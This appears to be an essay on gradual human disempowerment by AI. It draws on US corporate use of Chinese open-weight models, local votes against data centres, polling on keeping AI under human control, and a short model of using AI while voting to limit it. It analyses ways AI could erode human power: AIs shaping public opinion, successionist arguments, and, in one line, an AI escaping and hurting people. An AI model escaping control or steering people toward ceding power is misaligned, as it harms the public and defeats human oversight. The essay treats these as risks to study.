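Most people will never read this debate, so what they and their employers do may be a better guide to whether they would resist. Companies' use of Chinese AI models suggests that low prices can outweigh warnings. Many of these models are "open-weight", meaning anyone can download, adapt and run them on their own computers.

In November 2026 the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and another House committee published a joint report on this trend. Their Republican chairmen found that both startups and large companies were adopting Chinese models because they were cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best American ones. The chairmen called this a security risk, warning that companies could come to depend on the models and that Chinese developers were already changing the terms for some large commercial users.

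According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb told investigators that Chinese models help it handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. One model also summarises roughly 250,000 customer support cases and calls a day. DoorDash, a food delivery company, had deployed 25 families of Chinese models and estimated that replacing one of them, which was embedded in a larger system, could take six months.

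The chairmen compare this with the equipment that American phone companies bought from Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese manufacturers. In 2012 another House committee warned that the equipment threatened American networks. Small and rural phone companies kept buying it because it was affordable and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) quotes the cybersecurity expert Mark Montgomery, who expects companies to keep ignoring security to lower their initial costs.

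However, Airbnb and DoorDash run the models in the United States, which the committees accept greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China. One of the government warnings the committees cite also appeared in September 2026, five months after their investigation began. The Huawei case is therefore better evidence that companies will buy something cheap after a clear warning.

Each company that replaces an American model with a Chinese one decides by looking at its own costs. If the whole country becomes too dependent on AI, any one company will bear only a small part of the damage. This makes the example relevant to gradual disempowerment, even though switching models does not necessarily give AI any more work.

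Customers often have no say in these decisions. The House Homeland Security Committee notes that most Americans encounter AI every day without knowing it, for example when a pharmacy texts them about a prescription. Someone who books a room on Airbnb has not agreed to give AI a larger role in the economy, and even people who wanted to avoid AI would find it difficult.

Using AI is also different from letting it make decisions, but the first can lead to the second. An employee who reads an AI's summary of a complaint still decides what to do, although the AI has chosen which details she sees. Duvenaud expects something similar in politics. Politicians who take advice from AI may represent their voters better at first, then gradually come to do little more than pass on the AI's decisions. Wiblin told Duvenaud that he himself was already spending close to half his office time interacting with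 AI.

### Why voters rejected data centres

American voters had a chance to resist part of the AI boom on 3 November 2026. CNBC counted 41 local ballot measures in 10 states to restrict data centre construction, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry lost 40 of them, as Stanciuc reports in *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (2026).

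*Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that 77% of voters opposed the data centres. Supporters won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Elsewhere, voters banned construction or stopped all planned projects in their area. Citizens rather than officials had proposed more than half of the measures.

Most of the reasons for opposing data centres were local. Jamil Davis, who organises voters in northern Florida, said people brought up utility bills and data centres almost every time he knocked on a door. Opponents also complained about air pollution and how much water the centres use. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) adds that voters wanted local control and worried about how quickly the industry was expanding.

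Data centres also featured in campaigns for higher office, especially in Texas. Ruddock (2026) reports in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* that James Talarico, who won a Senate seat there, promised to end a data-centre tax exemption that may cost the state $3.3 billion. Gina Hinojosa, who won the race for governor, had called for a temporary ban on new data centres. Both candidates campaigned on many other issues, so their victories don't show how many votes they won by opposing data centres.

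The local results are clearer, but they come from places where people already felt strongly enough to put the question on the ballot, so the 77% is a poor estimate of national opinion. Voters also gave up very little, because if a town bans data centres, the company can build elsewhere and the town's residents can still use its AI. They might vote differently on a national limit that made AI slower or more expensive for everyone.

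A ban in one town could still matter if enough other towns followed. But if 40 towns act separately, companies can build just as many data centres elsewhere in the country.

### What Americans tell pollsters

A national poll suggests that people's concerns go beyond electricity bills. In the poll, by the Associated Press and the polling organisation NORC, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the speed was about right and 8% said it was too slow (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

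*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten Americans said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same about protecting workers. Only about half gave such importance to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China, President Trump's main reason for opposing a slowdown.

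These answers suggest that the public cares about more than bills and jobs. But "human control" can mean several things. Someone might want to stop an AI from escaping and hurting people but not mind if obedient AIs do nearly all the work, and that kind of control would not prevent gradual disempowerment.

People can also tell a pollster that human control is very important without having to sacrifice anything for it. Most of those polled thought economic growth was highly important too, and strict limits on AI might force them to choose between the two. The poll shows broad support for government action, but it doesn't measure how much people would give up for it.

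Even strong support might not produce effective limits, because politicians may find their promises unworkable, as Duvenaud expects. He also points out that when a government considers a decision important enough, it doesn't always let people vote on it, as with the decision to build nuclear weapons.

Public anger could grow as people lose their jobs, but it might not be directed at AI. Duvenaud thinks that if everyone lived on government payments, many would become full-time activists demanding more money for their own group. They would then compete over the income from AI, and might be reluctant to limit the AI that produces it.

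### How someone can use AI every day and vote to limit it

Suppose that AI is worth g a year to each user, and that each person's use does a total of h in harm, spread evenly over N people. The harm might be a slight fall in everyone's bargaining power with employers and the government. A user suffers only h / N from her own use. But if everyone uses AI, she suffers that much from each of N people, which adds up to h. She will use AI but prefer a rule that stops everyone from using it if

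h / N < g < h

Suppose a person gains £1,000 from using AI but loses £1,500 if all 50 million people use it. Her own use accounts for far less than a penny of that loss, so giving up AI alone would cost her almost £1,000 and help nobody very much. But when everyone uses it, each person is £500 worse off than if nobody did, so she has good reason to vote for a limit.

If h were only £400, she would still use AI but would vote against the limit. Her daily use would be the same in both cases, so you can't tell from it whether she would support the limit. The same would be true in practice, although real limits would usually be less strict than a complete ban and the harms would be much harder to measure.

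This also limits what Barnett can infer from aristocrats who profited from industry. A landowner might have bought railway shares because the railways were coming anyway, while wishing nobody would build them. To tell whether his interests had changed, we would need to know whether he would have signed a binding agreement to stop the railways.

A vote is closer to such an agreement than a purchase is, because the result binds everyone. The data centre votes suggest that many people would support a limit if they had to give up little for it. Whether they would give up a lot for one may depend partly on what they come to believe about AI.

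### Could AI change what people want?

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Jan Kulveit suggests that people find it painful to think about the dangers of AI while it keeps improving. Believing that replacing humanity would be good, heroic or inevitable relieves this discomfort, so he expects ideas like Barnett's to become more common.

His argument helps explain why people might stop resisting. But it is not evidence that Barnett is wrong, because a comforting belief can be true and frightening ideas also spread easily.

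AIs could also influence opinion directly. Duvenaud expects people to notice that AIs are biased but trust them anyway, much as they trust Wikipedia on most subjects despite its faults. He thinks anyone who controls how ChatGPT describes a controversial issue will largely decide which view most people consider normal. This influence could be hard to resist because AI would often be the best source available.

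He imagines a future in which people live comfortably on an acre of land that could instead support millions of virtual beings. Others in that society might come to see these people as selfish, and perhaps as bigots for defending their own species. Property taxes already encourage some older people to leave houses larger than they need. A higher tax on land could push humans out in the same way, without anyone stealing from them.

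The moral argument in this example is close to Barnett's own. If what a being is made of doesn't matter morally, and the acre could support millions of AIs whose preferences matter as much as a person's, the AIs' interests would seem to outweigh those of a few humans. Barnett would object to leaving people destitute, but he would need another principle to explain why humans should keep the land.

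A reader of *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* points out that pro-AI propaganda would have competition, because groups that want humans to stay in charge could also use AI to write for them. He thinks Voltaire persuaded French aristocrats that kings should have less power partly because Voltaire was right. He hopes that AIs competing for an audience would convince people to give up power only if that was the best choice.

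The hope that people would resist the shift depends on them choosing what to read and watch for good reasons. The success of clickbait suggests that a true and well-written case for human control could still lose to something more entertaining. But people would probably notice if the effects became bad enough, and AI-made media doesn't necessarily favour arguments for giving power to AI.

Governments could also limit what people's AIs will say or do. Duvenaud doubts that a state would let citizens use AIs that could help them organise a really effective protest against it. Officials might keep fully obedient AIs for themselves and allow everyone else only restricted versions. People who still wanted to limit the shift to AI might then get little help organising from their own AIs.
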